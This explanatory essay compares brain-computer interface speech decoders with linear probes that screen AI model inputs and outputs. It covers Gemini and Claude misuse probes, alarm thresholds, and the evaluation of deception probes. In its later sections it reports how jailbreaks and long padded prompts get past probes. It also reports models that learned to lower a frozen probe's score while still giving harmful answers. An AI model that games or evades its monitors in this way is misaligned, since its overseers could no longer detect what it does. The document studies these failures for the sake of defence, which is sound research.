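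Hearing speech explains only some of the false positives. In the pauses of the listening task, when participants heard nothing, the two classifiers reported speech 23.3% and 24.5% of the time. Three of the five participants had done the speaking and listening tasks on different days, and the usual level of brain signals changes between days. Rescaling each recording by its own rest periods reduced the first classifier's false positives to 7.5% in the pauses and 21.1% for heard syllables, although one participant's false positives increased. So some of the classifier's errors came from hearing speech, and others came from distribution shift, a difference between the data it was fitted on and the data it was used on.

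At a rate of 21%, a visitor's ten-syllable sentence would trigger about two false syllables. Schippers and colleagues did not test a decoder that works with whole sentences and a language model, and its rate could be quite different.

They found a possible remedy. Another classifier could tell speaking, listening and rest apart 91.7% of the time, compared with about 68% by chance. A BCI could run such a classifier first and pass on only the activity it labels as speaking. The designers would have to record the user listening as well as speaking, which most teams have had no reason to do. To find this kind of failure, they also have to test a decoder while the user isn't trying to communicate, and count any output as an error. The original classifier's 85.1% accuracy didn't reveal the problem because it was measured only on the speaking task.

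### Inner speech

Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, found the same overlap in people who need these devices. Their four participants, including Harrell, belonged to BrainGate2, a long-running American trial of implanted BCIs. The researchers recorded each participant's brain activity as they attempted to say, imagined saying, heard and silently read seven short words. From the activity of a woman paralysed by a stroke, a classifier identified the word she was hearing 92.1% of the time and the word she was attempting to say 80.0% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing.

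The words formed a similar pattern in all these conditions, but the differences between words were smaller when participants only imagined them, about half the size in one participant. Kunz and colleagues suggest that imagined words may produce too little activity to move the mouth, or that a gate further along the pathway may stop them.

A decoder can use this similarity. For a live test, the researchers trained decoders on up to an hour of imagined sentences, along with older recordings of attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, the word error rate was 14% for Harrell and 24% and 33% for two other participants. With 125,000 words, two participants had error rates between 26% and 54%. These rates are far higher than for Harrell's attempted speech, but all three participants preferred imagining the words because it took less effort and looked more natural.

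A decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on imagined sentences in all three people. This matters for privacy because such a decoder might pick up something the user never meant to say. The researchers looked for this in tasks that came with no instruction to use inner speech. In one, a participant had to remember three arrows and then move a joystick in those directions. The researchers could decode each arrow from activity in her speech area better than chance, probably because she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself. They could not decode the direction when she had only one arrow to remember, or when she had to copy a drawing made of three lines.

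In another task, Harrell and the woman who had had a stroke counted the shapes of a certain colour in a grid, always 10 to 20 of them. The researchers decoded their brain activity during the counting with a language model that could output only number words. The decoded numbers tended to rise as the task went on, so the decoder was probably picking up some of the counting. With the ordinary 125,000-word language model, the decoder produced an average of 0.45 number words per grid for Harrell and 2.0 for the woman, so most of the counting stayed private.

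Finally, the researchers asked the two participants to think about something verbal, such as a favourite film quote, and sometimes to clear their minds. For Harrell, the decoder produced an average of 22.3 words for the verbal prompts and 5.8 when he tried to think of nothing. Most of the text was gibberish. Kunz and colleagues did not publish it, partly for privacy and partly because they could not tell whether it matched what the participants had thought. Nobody else can check a private thought, so researchers have no ground truth for scoring this kind of output.

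### Keeping inner speech out of the output

Attempted and imagined speech do differ in one useful way. When Kunz and colleagues mixed the two kinds of trial in random order, the average activity shifted between them in a consistent direction, which they call the motor-intent dimension. If *c*<sub>att</sub> and *c*<sub>inn</sub> are the average patterns for attempted and inner speech, the direction is

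$$v = \frac{c_{att} - c_{inn}}{\lVert c_{att} - c_{inn}\rVert}$$

The researchers removed this component from a recording *x* by computing *x* − (*x·v*)*v*. A classifier then identified the words about as well as before, but more often confused attempted words with imagined ones. The direction therefore contains information about whether the person is trying to speak, but little about which word.

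A decoder can learn to use this difference. The team retrained one on attempted sentences labelled with their phonemes and imagined sentences labelled as silence. It decoded attempted speech as well as before and largely ignored inner speech. The team tested the method on recordings and has not yet tried it in live use.

That solution doesn't help someone who wants to communicate with inner speech, so the team also tested a password. The BCI shows nothing until it detects "chittychittybangbang", a phrase the user would rarely think by accident. One participant silently said 40 sentences, once with the phrase in front and once without it. The system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%), and the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval is about 93%.

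This result is promising, but the test was easy. All the sentences were prompted, whereas a user's own thoughts would continue all day. The phrase began half of the test sentences, and the researchers had built that frequency into the language model. In daily life the phrase would be much rarer, so even if the lock seldom opened by mistake, false unlocks might make up a large share of all unlocks.

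The lock also protects only against accidental output. Kunz and colleagues ran several of their analyses on stored recordings, and anyone with such recordings could apply a decoder that has no lock. The privacy mode on Harrell's system protects against this risk because it stores nothing.

### Sound in the wires

A decoder can also pick up signals that did not come from the brain. Roussel and colleagues (2020), in *Observation and assessment of acoustic contamination of electrophysiological brain signals*, examined recordings from five research centres and found signs of sound contamination at three. They think sound waves shake the cables and connectors between the electrodes and the amplifier, creating a small electrical signal. The human voice overlaps in frequency with the high-gamma band, the fast fluctuations that many speech decoders use as a measure of local brain activity.

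Adding the high-gamma band made it much easier to reconstruct the sound of a participant's speech from one heavily contaminated recording, but helped very little with a recording that had no significant contamination. A decoder fitted to the first recording would rely partly on the sound of the participant's voice as well as on brain activity, and it would lose that advantage with a paralysed user who makes no sound.

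The test relies on leaked sound keeping its frequency. If a voice at 120 hertz shakes the cable, the recording contains a 120-hertz signal that rises and falls with the voice, whereas a neuron responding to speech would not be expected to copy the pitch. Researchers correlate each frequency in the sound with each frequency in the neural recording and average the correlations for matching frequencies. They then shuffle the table of correlations many times and recalculate the average each time. If the real average is higher than nearly all the shuffled ones, sound has probably leaked in.

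Several groups have since adopted such checks. Schippers and colleagues found no contamination in their recordings. *Online speech synthesis using a chronically implanted brain–computer interface*, a study of a man with ALS, found one probably contaminated channel on three recording days and replaced its readings with the average of the neighbouring channels. The paper compares the risk to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's reactions. Mass General, the Boston hospital, also suggests recording from pins that aren't connected to any electrode, since anything these pick up can't be neural.

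*Representation of internal speech by single neurons in human supramarginal gyrus* argues that leaked sound would probably have reached all the recording channels, and reports that words could not be decoded from electrodes in an area that senses touch. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the contamination in the man with ALS seemed to affect a single channel. Roussel and colleagues accept that high-gamma activity contains real information about speech, but argue that researchers have to rule out leaked sound before they attribute a decoder's results to brain activity.

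### Brain recordings that worked no better than noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. A system that turned EEG into text would be valuable because it would need no surgery, and several groups reported encouraging results. But when Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) replaced the EEG with random numbers in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, they got about the same scores.

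Jo and colleagues started from a well-known design that feeds EEG into BART, a language model already trained on large amounts of text. The data came from people reading film reviews and Wikipedia articles while a camera tracked their eyes, so researchers knew which word each stretch of EEG belonged to. Jo and colleagues trained versions of the system on either EEG or noise, then tested each version on both. The table shows BLEU-1, the percentage of output words that also appear in the correct sentence.

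| Fitted on | Tested on | With the correct previous words | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | Noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| Noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| Noise | Noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

The two columns of scores differ because of teacher forcing, which means giving a language model the correct previous words each time it predicts the next one. This is a normal way to train such models, but earlier studies had also used it in testing. A real user could not supply the correct words, because the system is supposed to find them. With those words, a language model can often guess the next one without any brain data.

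One participant had read that a film was not particularly good but not monstrous either. With teacher forcing, the version trained on EEG and the version trained on noise produced the same garbled sentence. Without it, the EEG version produced a sentence about a man who "was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946". Its word error rate was 108%, worse than the 100% a blank output would get.

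We can only tell that a decoder uses brain data if it does better than an identical system fitted and tested on noise. In the table's mixed conditions, the version fitted on EEG did no worse when given noise, so it must have been ignoring its input.

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*, repeated the comparison with eight models on the same kind of data and again found no reliable difference between EEG and noise. They blame the data, because EEG changes so much from day to day that a model can learn little from one reading of a sentence. They therefore made a new dataset in which participants silently recalled the same sentences 4 or 16 times over several days. The models had to produce a list of numbers close to the one a language model assigns to the sentence, rather than text. Correlations with the correct lists were 9% to 17% for EEG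 and 1% to 7% for noise.

This is weak evidence that EEG can be turned into text. Participants repeated sentences across sessions, and the researchers split training and test data by session, so a model could score well by recognising sentences from its training data. For all eight models, the noise scores also match those on the older dataset to two decimal places, which is very unlikely if the team ran the noise test separately on the new data.

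Harrell's decoder also relies on a language model, but his use at home is a much harder test than a score on prompted sentences. He chooses what to say, the software isn't given his words in advance, and he confirms whether the text is right. A decoder that didn't use his brain activity would almost never produce the ten-word sentence he had in mind.

### Trials, injuries and approvals

None of these control tests is a legal requirement in itself. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether an implant may be tested and sold. According to FDA's *Regulatory Overview for Neurological Devices*, the agency sorts devices into three classes by risk, which determine the route to market. To try an unapproved implant in people, a team needs an investigational device exemption. The team usually starts with a feasibility study in a few people to look for safety problems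 and improve the design, then runs a larger pivotal study to gather the main evidence for approval. BrainGate2 is a pilot trial under such an exemption, and the ethics boards of the participating hospitals also had to approve it. Harrell's unsupervised use at home was part of this trial.

The BrainGate group's interim safety report, published in 2023, covers 14 people who had implants for a total of 12,203 days between 2004 and 2021. They had 68 adverse events related to the device, about one per person every six months, and six of these events were serious. The most common was irritated skin around the connector that passes through the scalp. Nobody had an infection inside the skull, died because of the device or needed it removed for safety reasons. These results are good for brain surgery in people who are already severely ill, but they cover injuries, not decoding errors such as printing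 the wrong word.

FDA's *Implanted Brain-Computer Interface (BCI) Devices for Patients with Paralysis or Amputation* (2021) gives companies and researchers nonbinding recommendations on laboratory testing and on the design of feasibility and pivotal studies. FDA describes these recommendations as its current thinking. Those on clinical testing cover reports of earlier investigations and study planning.

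The FDA has not required an explanation of the brain signal before a trial starts. Surgeons implanted Harrell's electrodes under the BrainGate2 exemption while neuroscientists still disagreed about what the motor cortex represents, and the team later replaced his decoder's network with one of a different design. Regulators can work without an explanation because a study directly measures what happens to people who use the device. But the results apply only to the kinds of people and conditions studied.

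Of the 112 studies that Dohle and colleagues reviewed, 71 had a single participant. They also report that the FDA has pointed out the lack of a suitable outcome measure, an agreed way to show that a BCI improves a patient's life. When their review appeared in July 2025, no implanted BCI for paralysis or loss of speech had regulatory approval for clinical use.

In the United States, the FDA gave a much narrower permission in 2025. It cleared Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7, a thin, flexible array that lies on the surface of the brain, for up to 30 days of implantation. Mavrych and colleagues, who highlight this clearance as a milestone in their August 2026 review, say that this route requires much less evidence than a permanent implant would. By comparison, Card and colleagues followed Harrell for 22 months. The number of trials is growing, but a company that wants to sell a permanent implant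 will have to show that it works in more than a handful of people.

### What a wrong reading costs

Harrell can tolerate an imperfect decoder because its mistakes are usually minor, such as a wrong word on a screen or a cursor in the wrong place, and he notices them and can correct them in a few seconds. If he stops trying to speak, the output mostly stops too.

Users can't always undo an error they notice. If the system reads out something a user was only thinking, the listener has already heard it. Schippers and colleagues warn that if a BCI often speaks when the user didn't intend it to, carers may start to disregard what it says, including the messages the user did intend. Some errors also matter more than others, and a wrong "yes" to a doctor's question about treatment could do harm before anyone corrects it.

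Decoding errors are more dangerous when the decoder controls a robotic arm or the user's own body than when it moves a cursor. A robotic arm that misreads its user can spill a hot drink or hit someone before the user reacts. When a decoder controls stimulation of the user's spinal cord, as in the "digital bridge" that let a man with tetraplegia walk, an error at the wrong moment could cause a fall. Dohle and colleagues report that, in studies published since 2020, robotic limbs and exoskeletons made up 16.9% of the devices that BCIs controlled, and electrical stimulation of the body made up 6.8%. Engineers can limit speed and force or add an emergency stop, but these measures work only if they take effect before the harm occurs.

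The most difficult case is a user who can't reject the decoder's output. One of Kunz and colleagues' participants, a 33-year-old man with ALS, depended on a ventilator and could move only his eyes. He can use his eyes to reject a sentence, but if he lost that movement, he could neither confirm the decoder's training examples nor tell anyone that its output was wrong. His family couldn't tell from fluent sentences whether the words were his, because Jo and colleagues' system also produced fluent sentences from noise. They would have to ask him questions whose answers they knew and the language model did not, and check that he got them right more often than chance.

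## Do linear probes in AI models do the same job?

AI developers now use probes to screen requests sent to their models. The model does not confirm or correct a probe's readings, so developers are in much the same position as the family of a man who can no longer reject his decoder's output. The developers have to check the readings against their own labelled examples.

### The formula

A linear probe takes the weighted sum *w·x + b* of an activation *x* and converts it into a probability:

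$$p = \sigma(w\cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function, *σ*, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose an activation had only three numbers, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6 and an offset of −0.5. The products add up to 1.7, the offset brings the score to 1.2, and the sigmoid gives a probability of 0.77. A probe with a threshold of 0.5 would flag this prompt, but one with a threshold of 0.9 would not. Real activations are much longer. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer.

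Developers usually find the weights by logistic regression. They take prompts labelled harmful or harmless and adjust *w* and *b* to minimize the total penalty, which is −ln *p* for each harmful prompt and −ln(1 − *p*) for each harmless one. If *p* is 0.77, the penalty is 0.26 for a harmful prompt and 1.47 for a harmless one.

A prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation, so the designers also need a rule for combining them. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) use the simplest rule, averaging the activations of all tokens before applying the formula.

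### Probe and decoder, item by item

| | BCI decoder | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A small, noisy sample of nearby cells | Every number the model computes at a layer |
| Labels | What the user was asked to do, or confirmed afterwards | Someone else's judgement of a text |
| Fitting | Regression or neural network training | Logistic regression |
| Threshold | Needed for clicks and for detecting speech, but not for a cursor's velocity | Needed for every alarm |
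| Drift | The signal changes within hours | The same input gives the same activation until developers change the model, but the inputs change |

Probes have an easier signal to work with than brain-computer interfaces do, because it is repeatable. Harrell's electrodes give different readings each time he says "door". Developers can run the same text through a model again and get the same activations, apart from tiny rounding differences, so they can compare any number of probes on identical cases. An automated search at Google DeepMind tried about 2,500 probe designs this way.

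Offline tests are also more reliable for probes than for decoders, because users compensate for a decoder's bias and a model doesn't compensate for a probe's. A probe should therefore do about as well in use as it did on recorded prompts, as long as the new prompts resemble them.

Activations give a probe a clean signal, but Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that the input completely determines them, so an ideal reader with the whole input could do at least as well as any probe. This limit doesn't apply to Harrell's decoder, because his electrodes are the best available source for the words he is trying to say. A probe for harmful requests has to be compared with any software that can read the request. The probe can still be the better choice if it takes less compute or picks up something that a practical text classifier misses.

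Linear probes differ from brain-computer interface decoders more in their labels than in their arithmetic. Harrell can confirm what he intended. Experts can disagree about whether a request is harmful, but they can inspect all the text they need to judge it. Labels are much harder to get for probes that look for deception, although *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that such probes beat every text monitor given only the model's actions.

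### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, January 2026) describes probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a prompt. The task is difficult because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. A request to explain how hackers exploited a software flaw in a famous breach is usually legitimate but closely resembles a request for help exploiting one. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled many of the examples.

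The team trained its probes mostly on short prompts, because storing the activations of long ones made training about 22 times more expensive. But Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so someone can put a harmful request next to a large amount of ordinary code. The plain linear probe, which averages its scores over all the tokens, missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones.

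The failure comes from averaging the scores of all the tokens. If a harmful request has 200 tokens that each score +4, and the 900,000 tokens of harmless code around it each score −1, the average is −0.999, almost the same as for the code alone. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, did little better and missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

The new designs look for the most suspicious part of the prompt instead. The team's preferred probe passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives the token a score *v*<sub>j</sub> and a weight *α*<sub>j</sub>. It then takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

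$$\text{score} = \max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

In the example, any run of ten tokens inside the harmful request scores 4, however much code surrounds it. But a long harmless prompt has hundreds of thousands of chances to get a high score. One of the designs that took maximums flagged 82% of long harmless prompts, while the preferred probe flagged 1.2%.

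The table compares it with the plain probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to classify the same requests. All figures are percentages. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

| | Linear probe, averaged | Preferred probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
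| Published jailbreaks missed | 70.5 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 47.6 | 42.5 | 20.7 |
| Legitimate security questions flagged | 11.4 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Weighted error | 6.2 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

The weighted error combines these rates and two others. It counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. The preferred probe is comparable to Flash on this measure and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

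The preferred probe is no longer linear. Probes have developed much like decoders, which engineers changed from weighted sums to neural networks to improve accuracy. In both cases, engineers improved the readout by changing how it combined the signals. Kramár and colleagues needed to know that harmful content can occupy a small part of a long prompt, but they didn't need to know how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

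### Asking a language model about the unclear cases

The team got its best results by combining the probe with a language model in a cascade. The cascade lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below a lower threshold, flags it if the score is above an upper threshold, and sends it to the language model if the score falls in between. When about 8% of prompts went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade with a lower error than Flash cost about a fiftieth as much. The margins of error are wide and most of them overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

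Oldfield and colleagues apply the same idea inside the probe. They add terms to the linear formula for pairs of numbers in the activation, then for larger groups. The software computes the linear score first and adds further terms only if the probability is too close to 50%. On some models, the extra terms improved accuracy by up to 10% for some categories of harmful prompt.

A speech BCI also pairs a fitted readout with a language model, but that model only scores how plausible sentences are. In the cascade, the language model receives the same prompt as Gemini and evaluates it separately, so its answer can be right even when the probe's output is useless.

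Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed Google's use of probes in the public versions of Gemini. However, their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who keep adapting to a defence, and they cite work arguing that doing so may be impossible. Conversations with several turns also remain a weakness, with 26% of attacks missed. They tested probes only on what users send to the model, not on its answers, and their results are too noisy for them to recommend one design over the others.

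### Anthropic's probe-based classifiers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses a probe to read answers as well as requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to stop Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its probe uses the formula above, where *x* is the activations from every layer joined into one list. About 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded jailbreak attempts got past this probe, and probes that used fewer layers did worse.

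Using a probe to monitor an answer as the model writes it raises the same labelling problem as Harrell's phonemes. Each label covers a whole exchange between a user and Claude and doesn't mark where the exchange turns harmful. If two exchanges begin identically and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout their shared opening, even though that opening is harmless.

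Cunningham and colleagues deal with this by first averaging the score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger an alarm. Then they weight each position's share of the penalty by how harmful the probe already rates it:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

Here *z̄*<sub>t</sub> is the averaged score at position *t*. If an exchange has scores of −3, −2 and 4, the last position gets 99.7% of the weight. The probe therefore receives almost no penalty for rating the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless, but a large one for a confident alarm in a harmless exchange.

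The probe adds very little computation because the model has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters would take about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

The probe nearly matched a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 but flagged more harmless science requests. The two also made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone. In the full system, the probe checks every exchange, and the Haiku classifier runs only when the probe's score passes a threshold. The final score is a weighted average, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

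Anthropic ran this system in a shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%, so the probe sent on about 110 exchanges for each one the system would have refused. At that threshold the probe would have been unusable as the only filter, but it works well as a first check that takes little compute. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1%, compared with 23.7% for Anthropic's first such system.

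Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to attack the system. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak, meaning a method that gets detailed answers to all eight test questions. The evidence is strong for a safeguard of this kind, though it comes from the developer. With substantial effort, experts outside the paid programme had found universal jailbreaks in an earlier version that lacked the probe.

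Anthropic's explanation of why the probe works is harder to accept. Its web page compares the activations the probe reads to Claude's "gut intuitions" about a request, but the detection rates would be the same if the probe were reading the text's subject matter and tone, which the activations must also carry. Ritchie and colleagues criticised the same step in brain imaging, where researchers inferred what brain activity represents from the fact that it can be decoded.

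### Good ranking, poor alarms

Researchers usually report a probe's quality as its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but the people who run a probe have to choose one, and they can tolerate only so many false alarms. They care about the false positive rate, the share of negative cases the probe flags, and the recall, the share of positive cases it catches.

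A probe can have a high AUROC and still have zero recall at the threshold its operators use. Suppose 8% of harmless cases score above every harmful case, and the other 92% score below every one. The AUROC is then 0.92. But if the operators can accept a false positive rate of at most 5%, they have to set the threshold among those top-scoring harmless cases, and the probe detects no harmful cases.

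Gao found a case like this with an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks using software tools. Someone had planted instructions in the data the agent received, and the monitor had to predict from the agent's activations whether it would follow them in any of ten attempts. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 real cases. Gao considers this test too small, having required at least 40 real cases for a firm conclusion. Two other monitors, set to allow 10% false alarms, produced 18.7% and 20.0% false alarms on new cases. In a larger comparison, a monitor for high-stakes requests had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64.2% of cases at the 5% setting.

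False alarms also add up over a long task. If an agent has ten independent chances to trigger one, each with a 5% probability, it will trigger at least one in about 40% of harmless tasks. Guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence, requires at least 59 independent harmless cases to set the threshold, because 0.95<sup>59</sup> is just under 0.05.

The click decoder is the closest of Harrell's decoders to a probe, because it turns a changing signal into a yes or no.

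### Moving a probe to a new model

Developers often start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Training it further changes its activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, October 2026) tests whether a probe fitted to a base model still works on models developed from it.

The study covered four base models and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a distilled model that DeepSeek had trained on about 800,000 examples curated with R1, its stronger reasoning model. Tsatsos fitted each probe to the base model's activations for the 450 prompts of XSTest, a set in which harmless and harmful prompts share the same alarming words. For example, some prompts are about killing a Python process and others are about killing a person. Tsatsos then applied each probe, with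 its weights unchanged, to the successors' activations.

The activations had changed considerably. Tsatsos found that the direction from the average activation on harmless prompts to the average on harmful ones had rotated by 17° to 35°. But the probes did about as well as before. Their AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 from base values of 0.878 to 0.931. On 2,474 prompts from other sources, their AUROC for telling harmful prompts from alarming but harmless ones changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

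A rotation of this size does little harm because a probe's score depends only on the part of the activation that lies along its weights. If the two groups of prompts form round clouds and the direction between them rotates by an angle *θ*, the probe keeps a share cos *θ* of the separation between the groups. The same cosine set the speed at which a misdirected cursor approached its target. At 30° the share is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.90. In the distilled models, the transferred probes kept between 88% and 98%, more than the angles predicted, probably because part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' scores. Directions that Tsatsos built from labels unrelated to safety rotated by similar amounts.

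Probes fitted to the successor models with the same 450 prompts had AUROCs only 0.006 to 0.033 higher than the transferred probes. Tsatsos calls the results similar rather than equivalent because the confidence intervals are too narrow and the study covers only two families of base model.

The threshold transferred much less well. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of those in another benchmark, OR-Bench. Both tests used the same base models, so a change of model did not cause this failure. At their default threshold, the base models' probes also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are not, compared with 0% to 3% of everyday instructions. On the distilled models, the share of harmful-sounding but harmless prompts flagged rose to between 38% and 68%.

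The probes seem to respond partly to how dangerous a prompt sounds. Tsatsos checked this by fitting a classifier to counts of letter sequences in the prompts, much as Jo and colleagues compared their EEG decoder with one fitted to noise. On XSTest, this text classifier reached 0.728, far below the probes. On OR-Bench, it reached 0.640 while the probes reached 0.669 to 0.840, so for one model the activations added almost nothing beyond the letter counts.

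### Recalibrating a probe

On each new day, Harrell's speech decoder adds a list of corrections *c* to its network's input. For a linear probe, the daily correction would reduce to a single number:

$$w\cdot(x + c) + b = w\cdot x + (b + w\cdot c)$$

Adding a correction to the activations is equivalent to changing the probe's offset or moving its threshold. A probe that still ranks prompts well after the model or traffic changes may therefore need only a new threshold. When the ranking also gets worse, as it did on OR-Bench, moving the threshold only trades missed attacks for false alarms.

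Setting a new threshold is easy if operators assume that nearly all traffic is harmless. Cunningham and colleagues set theirs so that classifiers flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Schippers and colleagues did something similar when they rescaled each brain recording by its own rest periods. Neither procedure needs fresh labels, but both set only the false alarm rate and don't measure how many real cases the readout now misses.

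To check whether a probe still detects harmful requests, operators need new examples of them. Harrell labels his own sentences by confirming them, but people who ask a chatbot for help with an attack don't report it afterwards, so somebody has to find or write such requests. When the model changes, operators can run their old labelled prompts through the new one, and the labels remain valid because they describe the prompts. The old prompts don't help when people start writing new kinds of prompts.

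### Who adapts to whom

A BCI user's brain adapts to the decoder because the user wants it to work and can see and correct its errors. A deployed chatbot doesn't adapt to its probe, since its weights stay the same while people use it. The people who write its prompts do adapt, and some of them want the probe to fail.

Developers can also make the model adapt by training it to lower the probe's score. Many researchers have warned against this, since the model might learn to lower the score without behaving any better, leaving the developers without a working monitor. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique". Researchers from Zurich and Tübingen tested the warning in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026).

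They began with two models that comply with harmful requests, a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse someone had removed and Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation. They fitted probes to 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. At each training step, the model wrote answers of its own, the probe scored their tokens, and the training software adjusted the model to reduce

$$\text{loss} = \max(0,\; 1 + z) + \beta \times \text{(drift from the original model)}$$

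where *z* is the probe's score, averaged in its effect over the tokens. A token with a score of 0.8 adds 1.8 to the loss, and a token at −1 or below adds nothing. The drift term measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved on ordinary instructions, to stop it from losing its other abilities.

In one version, the researchers kept the probe frozen. The probe's part of the loss fell to zero as the models' activations moved to the harmless side of the probe's boundary. But the models still produced harmful answers, scoring above 0.40 across 100 harmful test requests on StrongREJECT, which measures how harmful an answer is on a scale from 0 to 1.

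In the other version, they updated the probe after every training step by running the same labelled answers through the changed model. This time the harmful behaviour fell substantially, while scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following stayed close to the original model's. Ordinary safety training on pairs of better and worse answers worked less well with small amounts of data, and about equally well with 5,000 pairs.

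A similar experiment with Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, used probes for dishonesty. On a test of whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, its honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single updated linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of 16, any of which could flag dishonesty.

Ganguly and Carmena found the opposite with decoders, since their monkeys learned best when the decoder stayed fixed. Any pattern of neural activity that brings the cursor to the target is a success, because the monkey's task is only to move the cursor there. In probe training, the probe's output stands in for the behaviour that developers care about, so a change to the output counts as progress even if the behaviour stays the same. Updating the probe restores the connection between its output and the behaviour, much as ReFIT refits a decoder to what the user was trying to do.

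The researchers also tested whether the properties were still detectable by fitting new linear probes to the trained models and measuring AUROC on held-out examples. For harmfulness, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. For dishonesty, it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. Both properties therefore remained detectable, which counts against the strongest form of the warning. But the examples came from the same source as the training answers, and the researchers supplied them to the model. A probe that recognises harm in such texts might still miss it in answers the model writes itself.

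The models trained on harmfulness also didn't behave quite as a developer would want. They refused outright in at most 1% of their answers. When asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the Llama model said a "bomb" is a delicious dish and explained how to cook chicken fajitas. Many other answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text. The probe penalised harmful content but didn't specify what a good answer looks like. In the honesty experiment, by contrast, Qwen's answers stayed coherent and challenged false premises.

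All three models are small by current standards, and the attacks the researchers tried were not designed to defeat this kind of training, so it is unclear whether the result would hold under stronger training pressure.

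## Can a probe detect deception if nobody can confirm the reading?

Harrell can confirm or reject each sentence his decoder prints because he knows what he meant to say. Nobody can do this for a deception probe, which is meant to detect when a model's statement contradicts what the model itself treats as true. Its operators can't settle that by asking the model, because its honesty is in question. Researchers therefore fit and score these probes on staged examples. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argued that the field lacked examples anyone could confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the workarounds proposed so far were not enough on their own.

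A person can label a request for a misuse probe by reading it, but labeling deception can take more than the text, because the same words can be a lie from one model and true from another. In one test in *Telling FIBS*, two models gave the same denial of having a certain hidden goal. Only one of them had the goal, and the text didn't show which.

### What it takes to call a statement a lie

Most of this research defines lying as stating something the model believes to be false. "Believes" is a working term, and *Telling FIBS* accepts any of three kinds of evidence for it. The transcript may contain the fact, as when a tool reports an error and the model then says that all went well. The model may consistently give one answer when nothing is at stake and a different one under pressure. Or the model could hardly have done well in training without learning the fact, as with common knowledge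 and goals that researchers deliberately trained into it.

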